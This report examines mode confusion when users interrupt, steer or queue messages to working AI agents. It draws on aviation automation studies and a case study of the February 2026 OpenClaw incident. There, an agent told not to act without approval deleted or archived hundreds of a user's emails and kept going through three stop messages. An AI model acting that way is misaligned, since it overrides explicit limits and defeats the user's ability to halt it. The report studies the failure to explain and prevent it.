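# Mode confusion when people interrupt, redirect or queue messages to a working AI agent

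## Stopping, redirecting and queueing: the background

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, having software carry them out and reading the results. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as do personal agents that sort email or files. A single request can take minutes or hours. While the agent works, the user may notice a mistake, remember a requirement or think of another task, and send a message. Depending on the product and the timing, the message may stop the agent, redirect it or wait until it finishes, and users often cannot tell beforehand which will happen. The general term for this problem is mode confusion, a mismatch between what a user believes about a system's state and its actual state.

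### The agent loop, and where a message can enter

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes the cycle that drives Codex. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command or deleting an email. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, for hundreds of calls if necessary, until the model produces a message without a tool call and control returns to the user.

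Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's prompt to that handover. Anthropic, in its guide for developers who build on its agent software, counts every pass through the loop as a turn, so a job with three rounds of tool calls and a closing message is four turns by Anthropic's count and one in Codex. This report uses "turn" in Bolin's wider sense from here on, which suits the subject of interruption better because the user regains control when the turn ends. A tool boundary is the moment after tool calls finish and before the harness calls the model again.

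Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent settles on five folders: cache, logs, drafts, photos and exports. No backup exists. The model takes five seconds to choose each step, and each deletion takes twenty. If the product passes messages to the model at the first opportunity, the timeline looks like this:

| Seconds | What is happening | When a message sent now reaches the model |
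|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The model reads the request and asks to delete cache | 25 |
| 5–25 | The software deletes cache | 25 |
| 25–30 | The model reads the result and asks to delete logs | 50 |
| 30–50 | The software deletes logs | 50 |
| 50–125 | The same again for drafts, photos and exports | 75, 100 or 125 |
| 125–130 | The model writes its closing message | 130, as the start of a new turn |

A message sent at second 27 cannot save logs, even though no deletion is running at that moment, because the model is already writing its next tool call from a prompt that lacks the message. *Steering queue*, a documentation page for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can reach through Telegram or Discord, describes how the software starts the first tool call in a response without checking for waiting messages.

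A message also can't normally enter in the middle of a tool call. The model isn't running during the deletion, and the harness calls it again only when there is a result. The conversation format is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires every tool result to directly follow the tool call it answers, and any text from the user to come after the results. An API request that puts the text first fails with an error. OpenClaw partly works around this. For some tools, a "Send now" link stops the running tool early, so the call still gets a result, but sooner. The link also records that the user interrupted the tool and passes the message to the model immediately afterwards.

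The gap between two boundaries can be much longer than twenty seconds, and the user types into the same box however the deletions are run. A model may request all five deletions in one response. If the calls run one after another, OpenClaw checks for messages between them and, if it finds one, skips the calls that have not started. If they run in parallel, it checks only when every call in the batch has ended. If the model instead writes a single command that deletes all five folders, there is no boundary until the last folder is gone.

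### Three kinds of intervention

Interrupting an agent ends its current turn early. The software stops the running action if it can, the agent drops the rest of its plan, and the user's message, if there is one, starts a new turn. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call and the agent waits for its next instruction, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Interrupting does not undo what the agent has already done.

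Redirecting an agent, which most products call steering, means giving it new instructions within the current turn. The running action finishes, and the message enters at the next tool boundary. The model can then drop, change or continue with the remaining steps. GitHub, whose Copilot software lets developers choose how to deliver a message, describes steering as best-effort. A steering message that arrives too late for the turn moves to the front of the queue.

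Queueing a message holds it until the current turn ends. The agent finishes the running action and the rest of its plan, and then the message starts a new turn. When a user explicitly queues a message in OpenClaw, they get a notice that it "hasn't changed the work already in progress." OpenClaw sends no such notice when a message meant to steer the agent falls back to the queue, though its control panel labels the message as queued.

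An interrupt is a command to the harness that takes effect however the model interprets it, while a redirect is text for the model to read and act on. The word "stop" typed as an ordinary message is therefore usually not an interrupt. OpenClaw has a separate path for its stop command and warns that a plain-language request to stop, whether steered or queued, does not confirm that the work has stopped.

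Products differ in how they treat a plain message by default, even within one company. GitHub's developer kit queues a message unless the programmer asks for steering. GitHub's command-line program treats everything the user sends during a task as steering and offers no separate queue. OpenClaw steers by default.

### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a system that determines what a given input will do. In Aviation Today, human-factors consultant Victor Riley gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player but turns off the television instead, because the remote was in TV mode. This is a mode error, an action that would have been right in the mode the user believed the system was in but is wrong in the actual one. Turning the ignition key when the engine is already running is another example. Pilots make such errors with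 autopilots, where the stakes are far higher.

The name comes from early text editors, in which the same keys entered text in one mode and gave commands in the other. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman examined about a thousand recorded mishaps, 200 of them from a personal collection, and found mode errors most often among computer users. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the entire manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion.

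Norman's scheme separates these errors from others that an onlooker might confuse with them. A user who tells an agent to delete photos, wrongly believing that copies exist elsewhere, has made a bad decision, and Norman does not count bad decisions as slips at all. A user who reaches for Escape and hits the key beside it has made a slip of the finger. In a mode error the goal is sound and the keystroke is accurate. The user wants the deletions to end, types a clear instruction and presses Enter exactly as intended; what the user has got wrong is the situation. (Norman does file mode errors among slips, but among those that arise as the intention forms, before any finger moves.)

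So neither more careful typing nor better judgement about which folders to keep helps against a mode error. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises Norman's remedy as better feedback about the state of the system. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, the breakdown requires both a user who loses track of the configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

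*The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) describes an experiment in which 12 expert and 12 novice users inserted words into a document while a second task kept interrupting them. Participants entered text mode by pressing a key in some conditions and by holding down a foot pedal in others, and in half of the conditions the screen turned dark pink for as long as text mode lasted. Both the pink screen and the pedal reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. On the broader of two ways of counting errors, the pedal accounted for 15.6% of the variance and the screen for 4.8%. The experts made more errors than the novices on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a pedal that users had to keep pressed made the mode more noticeable than one that latched in place. Sellen and colleagues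 concluded that modes are safer when the user has to hold them in place than when the system maintains them.

An agent's modes are the less safe kind because they change without the user doing anything. The agent goes from running a command to calling the model to sitting idle, quite possibly while the user is typing a sentence.

### What the user meant and what the system did

In the five-folder example, the user might press Enter at second 40, when half of the logs folder is gone. The user may have meant to stop the agent, redirect it or queue another job, and the system may do any of the three.

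| | System stops | System redirects | System queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meant stop:** "Stop, I need what's left" | Work halts at 40; drafts, photos and exports survive | Work halts at 50 if the model complies; the same three survive | All five folders are gone when the message arrives at 130 |
| **Meant redirect:** "Leave photos alone" | Work halts at 40; photos survives, but drafts and exports remain too | From 50 the agent skips photos and finishes the rest | Photos is gone at 100; the message arrives at 130 |
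| **Meant queue:** "Then list what you deleted" | Work halts at 40 with logs half gone; the list covers a half-done job | The list may come at 50, with two folders on it | The list comes after 130 and covers all five |

On the diagonal the user gets what they meant. A stop that turns into a redirect costs ten more seconds of deletion and the remainder of logs, provided that the model obeys and has not bundled the deletions into one command. A stop that turns into a queue costs three folders, after which the agent begins a new turn with an instruction to stop something it has already finished. A redirect that turns into a queue costs only photos, but photos was the one folder the user cared to name. (The loss need not concern files: in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's email.)

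Mistakes in the other direction are mostly a nuisance. If a user meant to redirect the agent and it stops instead, the user loses no more files but must restate the job. If the user only wanted a list after the deletions and the agent stops, the user must restart the deletions. If the harness delivers the request for a list as steering, the list comes too early, and the model might not resume the deletions where it left off.

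Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, offer a way to state the asymmetry exactly. They sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the world.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- Compensable actions allow only a repair, such as a correction sent after a mistaken email.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of something, allow none, or none at a bearable price.

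The loss from adapting to a new instruction is then the effort of repair plus the work abandoned. If the user meant to queue a message but the agent stopped, the loss is almost entirely abandoned work, which the agent can do again. If the user meant to stop the agent but the message was queued, the loss comes from repair, and an irreversible action can't be repaired. Zhai and colleagues show, directly from their definitions, that once an irreversible action conflicts with the new instruction, no algorithm can satisfy that instruction in full.

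The same mistake can therefore be trivial or ruinous, depending on which tool the agent is using. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user who stops it late can still undo the edits. Anthropic notes that Claude Code cannot do the same for actions on remote databases or deployed services.

Zhai and colleagues tested how agents handle revisions in 1,008 runs on simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks. In each run, a revision contradicted something the agent had already done. Agents that undid everything and started again scored 3.17 out of 5 for conformity with the revised request, but threw away 11.4 completed actions per run. Agents that ignored the revision threw away nothing but scored 1.99. The gap in scores depended heavily on the kind of revision. When the revision added a requirement, ignoring it scored 3.19 and restarting scored 3.34; when it replaced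 a requirement, the scores were 1.50 and 3.08. These results are only a rough guide to queueing. Ignoring a message is harsher than queueing it, since the agent eventually reads a queued message. A language model also did the scoring, and the tools were simulated, with nothing of value at stake. The pattern still fits the table, where late delivery is tolerable for additions and bad for corrections.

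Stopping an agent can also lose work. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) lists the loss of partial context among the drawbacks of aborting and restarting, and a stop in the middle of moving a folder can leave half the files in each place. GitHub advises developers to default to queueing because it is predictable and does not disrupt work in progress. That default is reasonable for an afterthought about documentation. When a user has just seen the wrong folder disappear, queueing is the more harmful mistake, because the agent keeps working while the message waits.

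### Corrigibility in principle and in practice

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, including shutdown, without resisting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, presented it as a new problem area in *New paper* (2014). There, a corrigible system is one that cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Later definitions differ. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, require the system to follow a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, requires goals that allow changes "requested through designated channels", and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the shutdown button of earlier work with a shutdown request of any form.

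These definitions concern how the system treats the people who correct it. The agent that kept deleting for 85 seconds after its user wrote "stop" did not resist or manipulate anyone, and it might well have halted if the message had reached the model at second 50. The difficulty was that the user thought the text box was a designated channel in Hudson's sense, but it was not one during that turn.

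Practical corrigibility is whether a person's attempt to correct a running system changes its behavior in time, given the model, the interface and the surrounding software. A correction can fail because the model doesn't adapt to it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that even capable web agents often continue with outdated assumptions after an update. A correction can also fail before it reaches the model. Training the model to be more obedient does not help in that case, because even a fully willing agent will delete the photos if the harness doesn't deliver the message until second 130.

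## Airline cockpits: pilots who lost track of what the autopilot would do

Airline pilots met a version of this problem in the 1980s, when manufacturers began fitting airliners with flight management systems, computers that can fly most of a trip from a route the crew has typed in. Crews found that the aircraft sometimes did things they hadn't asked for, or failed to do things they had. Nadine Sarter and David Woods investigated why in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a report for NASA that combines a survey of pilots, observations of crews in training and a simulator experiment, all on the Boeing 737-300.

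A pilot of that aircraft can instruct the automation through a panel of knobs and buttons or through a keyboard with a small screen. On the panel, the pilot dials in a target, such as an altitude or a heading, and presses the button for a mode that will bring the aircraft to it. On the keyboard, the pilot enters the whole route with its speeds and altitudes. Two further modes, one for the vertical path and one for the lateral path, follow that stored plan without more input. The display in front of each pilot shows the active modes as short labels. The pilot can change altitude in at least five ways, and a target that governs the aircraft in one mode may have no effect in another.

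### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and got 135 replies. About two thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. The incidents they described are more useful than these percentages, which are unreliable estimates for pilots in general because only 15% replied and pilots with incidents to report may have been more likely to do so.

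Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. In the most common case, a pilot selects the vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. If the rate is too steep, the airspeed drifts out of its target range, and the system switches by itself to a mode that protects the airspeed instead. The rate of climb or descent can then change sharply.

Other surprises began with a computer entry that took effect much later. In one report, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, with every system engaged, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet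 a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

Six pilots had been unable to leave the approach mode, which steers the aircraft down two radio beams to the runway. One crew was already on the beams when they were suddenly told to hold altitude and turn left 90 degrees. They tried altitude hold and then a new heading, but neither mode engaged. They finally switched off all the automation.

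### Twenty pilots in a simulator

The survey supplied the traps for the experiment. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, one at a time, with an instructor in the other seat who also played air traffic control. Fourteen had about a thousand hours' experience, on average, in highly automated cockpits, and six were about to finish their training on the 737-300. An observer introduced failures, and the pilots answered questions at quiet moments. Fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. They did much worse on the less ordinary situations:

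| Question | Right answer | How the 20 pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| How would you abort the takeoff at 40 knots? | Pull the throttles back and disconnect the autothrottle, which otherwise pushes them forward again | 4 said so at once; 16 left out the autothrottle, and 3 of those saw the omission when prompted |
| Which labels for the thrust mode will appear during the takeoff run? | Two, one after the other | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
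| When does the go-around mode, which climbs away from an abandoned landing, become available? | Below 2,000 feet | 5 knew; 8 knew that it depended on altitude but not which; 7 guessed wrong or had no idea |
| How would you leave the approach mode once the aircraft is on the beams? | Any of three methods | 6 named two or three; 7 mixed a working method with one that has no effect; 7 knew none |

On the aborted takeoff, thirteen pilots did not understand what the autothrottle does during the takeoff run. Another three could explain it in the debriefing but had not thought of it when it mattered. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. One of the four pilots who answered correctly thought the step was standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it. No one actually had to abort, and two pilots argued that they could have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted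 that they would have, since a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move again has no reason to hold them.

The question about the approach mode is the most relevant to stop commands. Six pilots wrongly expected that pressing the approach button a second time would switch the mode off. Five thought that selecting another vertical mode would do it, which is what the crew in the survey had tried. If a controller orders a turn because another aircraft is in the way, pilots don't have time to try methods that fail.

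Pilots were also slow to notice when something disappeared. When the observer cut the vertical landing beam, its marks vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at that display.

Experience helped in some areas. All six trainees failed to say what happens if the climb in vertical speed mode is too steep, compared with five of the fourteen experienced pilots. But experienced pilots relied on a few familiar modes, and ordinary flights seldom exposed the gaps in what they knew. After the session, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." The sample was small and made up entirely of volunteers, but the results still give a reason to think that surveys understate the problem, because pilots can't report gaps they don't know they have.

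### What the studies added to the idea of mode error

Norman's concept of mode errors came from devices such as text editors, which do nothing until the user presses a key. In an early version of their 1995 paper on supervisory control, included in the NASA report, Sarter and Woods argue that this concept does not cover machines that keep acting on their own. An airliner can change mode because it has reached a target altitude, because it is close to a speed limit or because the other pilot has pressed something. The crew can therefore go wrong by doing nothing when they should have stepped in. They need mode awareness, which Sarter and Woods define as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

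*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes the captain of a 737 that hit another aircraft's wake during a turn in 2007. The turbulence knocked the flight guidance out of the mode that was taking the aircraft to its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller told them to correct their course, which ended up about 70 degrees off.

Even when a pilot operates a control, the result may depend on conditions unrelated to that control. Sarter and Woods discuss the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, India, in 1990. A pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without expecting the mode to change. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, this engaged a mode called open descent. The engines went to idle, and the system maintained speed by descending steeply, without applying the altitude limits in the flight plan. Only ten seconds before impact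 did the crew discover what had happened, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Another finding from the simulator bears directly on AI agents. Eleven times, pilots entered a new target without engaging the mode that would make the aircraft follow it, and some were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Five of the six trainees and two of the fourteen experienced pilots did this at least once. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were addressing the machine as they would a colleague. A human copilot who heard the new altitude would have known to fly to it.

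### Automation surprises, and how to stop the machine

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines automation surprises as situations in which crews are "surprised by actions taken (or not taken) by the autoflight system". The surprise comes late in a process that begins with a mismatch between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set up to do. The mismatch can result from a mode error or from an indirect mode change, in which the system switches modes because of its internal logic, the conditions it senses or the way it processes an earlier input. Crews generally fail to spot the mismatch on the displays. They discover it when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, for example by flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to respond.

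In their account, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just received a command, the crew misunderstands how it works, and it gives weak feedback. Most such breakdowns end harmlessly because pilots are skilled at working around them.

Woods and Sarter also paraphrase questions they heard from pilots, extending a list by the researcher Earl Wiener. They include "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" A crew can stop the automation by switching it off and flying by hand, and people who run pilot training told Woods and Sarter that knowing "when to click it off" was the most important thing to learn. Yet pilots often persist too long with a mode that is not working. One pilot explained not turning it off by saying, "I tried to get it to do what I had programmed".

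Switching the automation off also has a drawback. Woods and Sarter argue that if this is the only remedy, either the machine does the whole job without using what the person knows, or the person takes over a deteriorating situation without the tools that were doing the work. They want people to be able to take control of one part of a problem, or make a general correction, while the automation continues with the rest. This is close to what AI products now call steering, and it is a good argument for offering that control, though not as a substitute for a stop that works.

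### Strasbourg and Nagoya

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, France. Mica Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, lists the crash as a possible mode error in which the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft of the period that made this mistake easy. Pilots entered rates and angles through the same display, and the active display mode determined which one a number meant. The two looked almost alike on the screen, though they are easy to tell apart when spoken. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree slope loses just under 900 feet per minute, so 3,300 is nearly four times the intended rate.

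The accident report, as quoted by Rosenkrans, attributes the abnormal descent to "an unintentional command on the part of the crew", who believed that the autopilot was in a different vertical mode. This is a mode error in Norman's original sense. Woods and Sarter think the failure in crashes of this type lies in the coordination between crew and machine. According to them, designers tended to overlook this and respond that the system had "performed as designed".

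An Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The go-around mode was active during the approach. The crew's corrections worked against it, and they lost control of the aircraft. According to Rosenkrans, people in the industry cite this accident most often when explaining how mode confusion came to their attention. Rosenkrans also quotes the US aviation regulator on the "conflicting actions taken by the flight crew and the airplane's autopilot".

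The Strasbourg crew did not know that anything needed correcting, while the Nagoya crew were making corrections that the automation was working against. The useful step in such a conflict is to leave the mode, which requires knowing that it is active and how to get out of it. In the 737 simulator, which represents a different aircraft, only 5 of 20 pilots could say when the go-around mode becomes available, and 7 knew no way to leave the approach mode.

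### Whether pilots read the mode display

Airliners already show the autopilot's mode, but pilots often miss changes to it, so a clearer display may not be enough to prevent confusion. On some Boeing displays, a green box appears briefly around a label that has just changed. Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites found that 30 to 40% of these changes go undetected. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

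A pilot who misses a change may never have looked at the label, or may have looked without recognizing what it meant. Eye tracking can help distinguish these cases. Sarter ran an eye-tracking experiment with Randall Mumaw of Boeing and the psychologist Christopher Wickens, and *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Twenty pilots who flew only the Boeing 747-400 made a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. At three points, the researchers put an artificial mode label on the display to see whether the pilots would notice.

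The results appeared in 2007. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, gives the figures for one of the traps. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode labelled VNAV ALT, which would keep it level when it was due to descend. The pilots needed VNAV PTH to descend. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it, and seven apparently never looked at it. Many of those who failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why the aircraft had stayed level.

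A brighter label could have helped the seven at most. The nine had the information in front of them but either didn't know that VNAV ALT means the aircraft will not descend or didn't recall it. They may not even have been paying attention to the label, since Mumaw and Billman point out that people can stare at a display while thinking about something else. A second pilot doesn't necessarily catch what the first one misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked eye movements in Boeing 737 cockpits and suggests that what investigators call inadequate monitoring may partly be two pilots watching the same instruments.

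Some display changes can help. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) reports better awareness when a green border surrounds the flight value that a mode change affects, such as the altitude. This is probably because pilots already look at the altitude, whereas the mode label is an extra thing to check.

Woods and Sarter had already judged that minor changes to the mode labels were unlikely to help much. They asked for fewer modes and for displays that emphasise transitions and what should happen next. Rosenkrans describes a later concept from Boeing designers along these lines. It has seven modes, where a typical airliner has about 25, and its labels describe what the aircraft is doing, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN. In an agent's interface, a small "queued" tag would be the equivalent of VNAV ALT, and a line such as "the agent will read this after it has deleted the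 remaining four folders" would be the equivalent of CLIMB. A user who has never read the manual and types "stop" would understand only from the longer message that the agent is still deleting folders.

### How far the comparison carries to AI agents

None of this cockpit research measured how people handle a language model, and its mechanisms carry over better than its percentages. GitHub's fallback queues a steering message that arrives too late. This is an indirect mode change, like the 200-foot band at Bangalore, because the same input has a different result under a condition the user can't easily see. A queued message also resembles the stale cruise altitude because nothing looks wrong until it should have taken effect.

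Queueing messages may also slow the user's recovery when something goes wrong. Endsley summarises research that compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. After an automation failure, people recovered most slowly when they had been able to queue tasks in advance, and she describes them as the furthest "out of the loop". Someone who queues five jobs for an agent and turns to other work is in much the same position when the second job goes wrong.

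The most visible difference between pilots and agent users is training. Pilots train for each aircraft type and then fly it for hundreds of hours, while most agent users start without training. Agent users won't necessarily do worse than the pilots did, because an agent has only a handful of states, while an airliner has dozens of modes in combination. But what they learn may not stay accurate. In the 737 survey, 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected, largely because one airline's fleet used three slightly different software versions. An agent user may work with several products that treat the same message differently, and any of them can change with an update.

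Pilots also sit in front of their instruments, though they may have only seconds to react when something goes wrong, as at Bangalore. An agent's user may have only seconds too, as in the five-folder example, but may just as easily be in a meeting or asleep. Even a well-designed indicator doesn't help someone who isn't looking at it. Protections that don't depend on monitoring, such as a pause before irreversible actions, are therefore more relevant for long unattended jobs.

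A crew that switches off the automation has to fly by hand immediately, often in the same situation that caused the confusion. An agent that halts usually leaves things as they are, so the user has time to decide what to do next. Woods and Sarter's objection to "interrupt and take over" is therefore weaker for agents, except when the agent leaves something half finished that the user can't complete alone, such as a change to a live database.

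The last difference is that people instruct agents in free text. Turning a knob in a known mode has one effect, but a message to an agent can be misdelivered or misinterpreted, and a mode display helps only with delivery. Short codes can also be misread. Before the crash near Cali, Colombia, as Endsley recounts, the crew typed R for a beacon called Rozo, but in the computer's database R stood for Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali, and the crew took more than a minute to notice.

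Unlike the setting on a cockpit dial, a free-text message can also state the user's purpose, as "Stop, I need what's left" does. Sarter and Woods considered safeguards that compare an input with the user's intention and block or query a mismatch. They saw a serious obstacle, because the system would have to infer the intention from context, and one that couldn't would query almost every action. Language models can often make that inference. A harness could have a model check whether each waiting message shows that the user wants to stop, and halt the work as soon as one does. After a false alarm, the user would usually have to do no more than restart the job.

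## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026, OpenClaw recognised a request to stop only if the entire message matched an entry on a short list. That month Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, sent her OpenClaw agent three orders to stop clearing out her email, none of which was on the list.

### Three minutes on a phone

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and wrote to it through a chat app. She had tried it for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email in other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."

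The agent began deleting email without asking. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the chat, in which the agent's commands appear between her messages. One command has the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for mail on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed all the processes on it.

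Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The reply is poor evidence of what the model had in its prompt during the deletions, because Yue's question had just repeated the instruction.

Reports differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200. The agent told Yue it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, also gives hundreds. Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford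 telling a conference that OpenClaw "deleted her entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

"Hundreds" is the safest figure, though it comes from the agent's summary of its own work, which isn't a count. Some of those emails may not have been lost, because archiving leaves a message in the account and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. Many of the agent's actions were probably reversible, in Zhai and colleagues' terms.

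### How compaction can remove an instruction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is its context window. The harness adds every tool result to the prompt, so a long job eventually fills the window. OpenClaw then compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a short summary. An instruction in the older part stays in the prompt only if the summary includes it.

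Yue believes this is how her agent lost the instruction to wait. She wrote that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction". The toy inbox was presumably too small to fill the context window, so the instruction would have stayed in the prompt word for word throughout her weeks of testing, and the tests would never have covered compaction.

A condition like Yue's is also easy to lose in a summary. The summary could record that the user wants old mail sorted out and which messages to keep, and seem accurate even without the clause that forbids the agent from acting. The agent's comment about a keep list fits this reading, since it suggests the agent still had some details of the task.

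The explanation still comes only from Yue. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that the public has no session logs, full transcript or postmortem from the project. Models also sometimes break instructions that are still in their prompt, and a reader can't tell from a screenshot whether that happened or the instruction was lost.

Tom's Hardware reported that after the incident the agent wrote the rule into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. The rule is less likely to be lost there, but the model still has to follow it. A harness that blocked every delete command until the user approved it would protect the mail even if the model had lost the rule.

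Compaction does not explain why the agent kept going after 6:01. It condenses the older part of a conversation, and Yue's orders to stop, if they entered the conversation at all, would have been the newest part.

### Where a message went while the agent was busy

When a message reached a busy agent, OpenClaw first checked whether it was a stop command. If it wasn't, a setting called the queue mode determined what happened next. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), dated 3 January, gives "collect" as the default mode for every chat app. In this mode, the software held messages until the turn ended, waited until one second had passed without a new message, and then passed them to the model together. It held up to 20 messages. Beyond that, it dropped some and kept a short list of their contents.

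The modes would have treated Yue's four messages very differently:

| Queue mode in January 2026 | What the software did with a message sent during a turn | What Yue's messages would have done |
|---|---|---|
| collect (the default) | Held it and merged it with any others into one new turn | Reached the model together, after the deletions |
| followup | Held it for a later turn | Reached the model after the deletions |
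| steer | Inserted it at the next tool boundary and cancelled the tool calls still to come | Reached the model one by one, starting when the command running at 6:00 had finished |
| interrupt | Ended the turn and started a new one with the newest message | Ended the deletions at 6:00, with the question |

The names did little to help users choose between the modes. In January, "queue" was another name for "steer", so a user who chose "queue" to make messages wait got the opposite behavior.

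The January default was very probably still in place when Yue's agent ran. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), the documentation of a project derived from OpenClaw, preserves a version of the same page dated 16 January that also lists collect as the default. OpenClaw Optimization's *Streaming Responsiveness & Queue Mode*, a user's notes from about March, describes the default in the same way. The author objects that a message sent during a run of eight tool calls has no effect until all eight finish, leaving no way to say "stop, do this instead". OpenClaw did not change the default until April.

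Yue could have changed the setting, but the screenshot suggests that her installation used collect. The agent ran several commands while she was writing, so it probably passed several tool boundaries. Under steer, the model would have received "Do not do that" at one of them. It might have continued anyway, but the simpler explanation is that the message was still waiting. That would also explain why the agent did not answer even the harmless question at 6:00.

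Even steering might not have saved much mail. "Keep looping until we clear everything old" seems to describe a single command that repeats until the old mail is gone. If so, a steered message would have waited until the whole loop finished, as it would for one command that deletes all five folders.

### The words that counted as a stop

Stop commands bypassed the queue. Before OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the software accepted "/stop" and six bare words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. It ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces, but the message otherwise had to match one of these entries exactly. The same six words were already in OpenClaw's *fix* for stopping subagents, which dates from when the project was called Clawdbot.

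"Stop don't do anything" therefore failed, although it begins with a word that would have ended the turn if Yue had sent it alone. By the same rule "Stop!" would have failed too, because of the exclamation mark. The table shows which of her messages counted as a stop before and after the repair:

| Message | Old list | First version of the repair | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question at 6:00 | No | No | No |
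| "Do not do that" | No | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenClaw (2026) published the fix in release 2026.2.24, with stop words in at least nine other languages. The release notes use "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example, so the inbox deletion almost certainly prompted the change. The new code ignores punctuation at the end of a message and accepts the curly apostrophe that phones tend to insert, so "Stop don't do anything" matches with either kind of apostrophe.

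The developers were evidently unsure whether "do not do that" should stop the agent. The first version of the fix included a test to make sure that it didn't, but the release added the phrase as a stop command. Both choices are defensible because the phrase can mean "leave out that step" or "end the whole job". OpenClaw now always treats it as "end the whole job".

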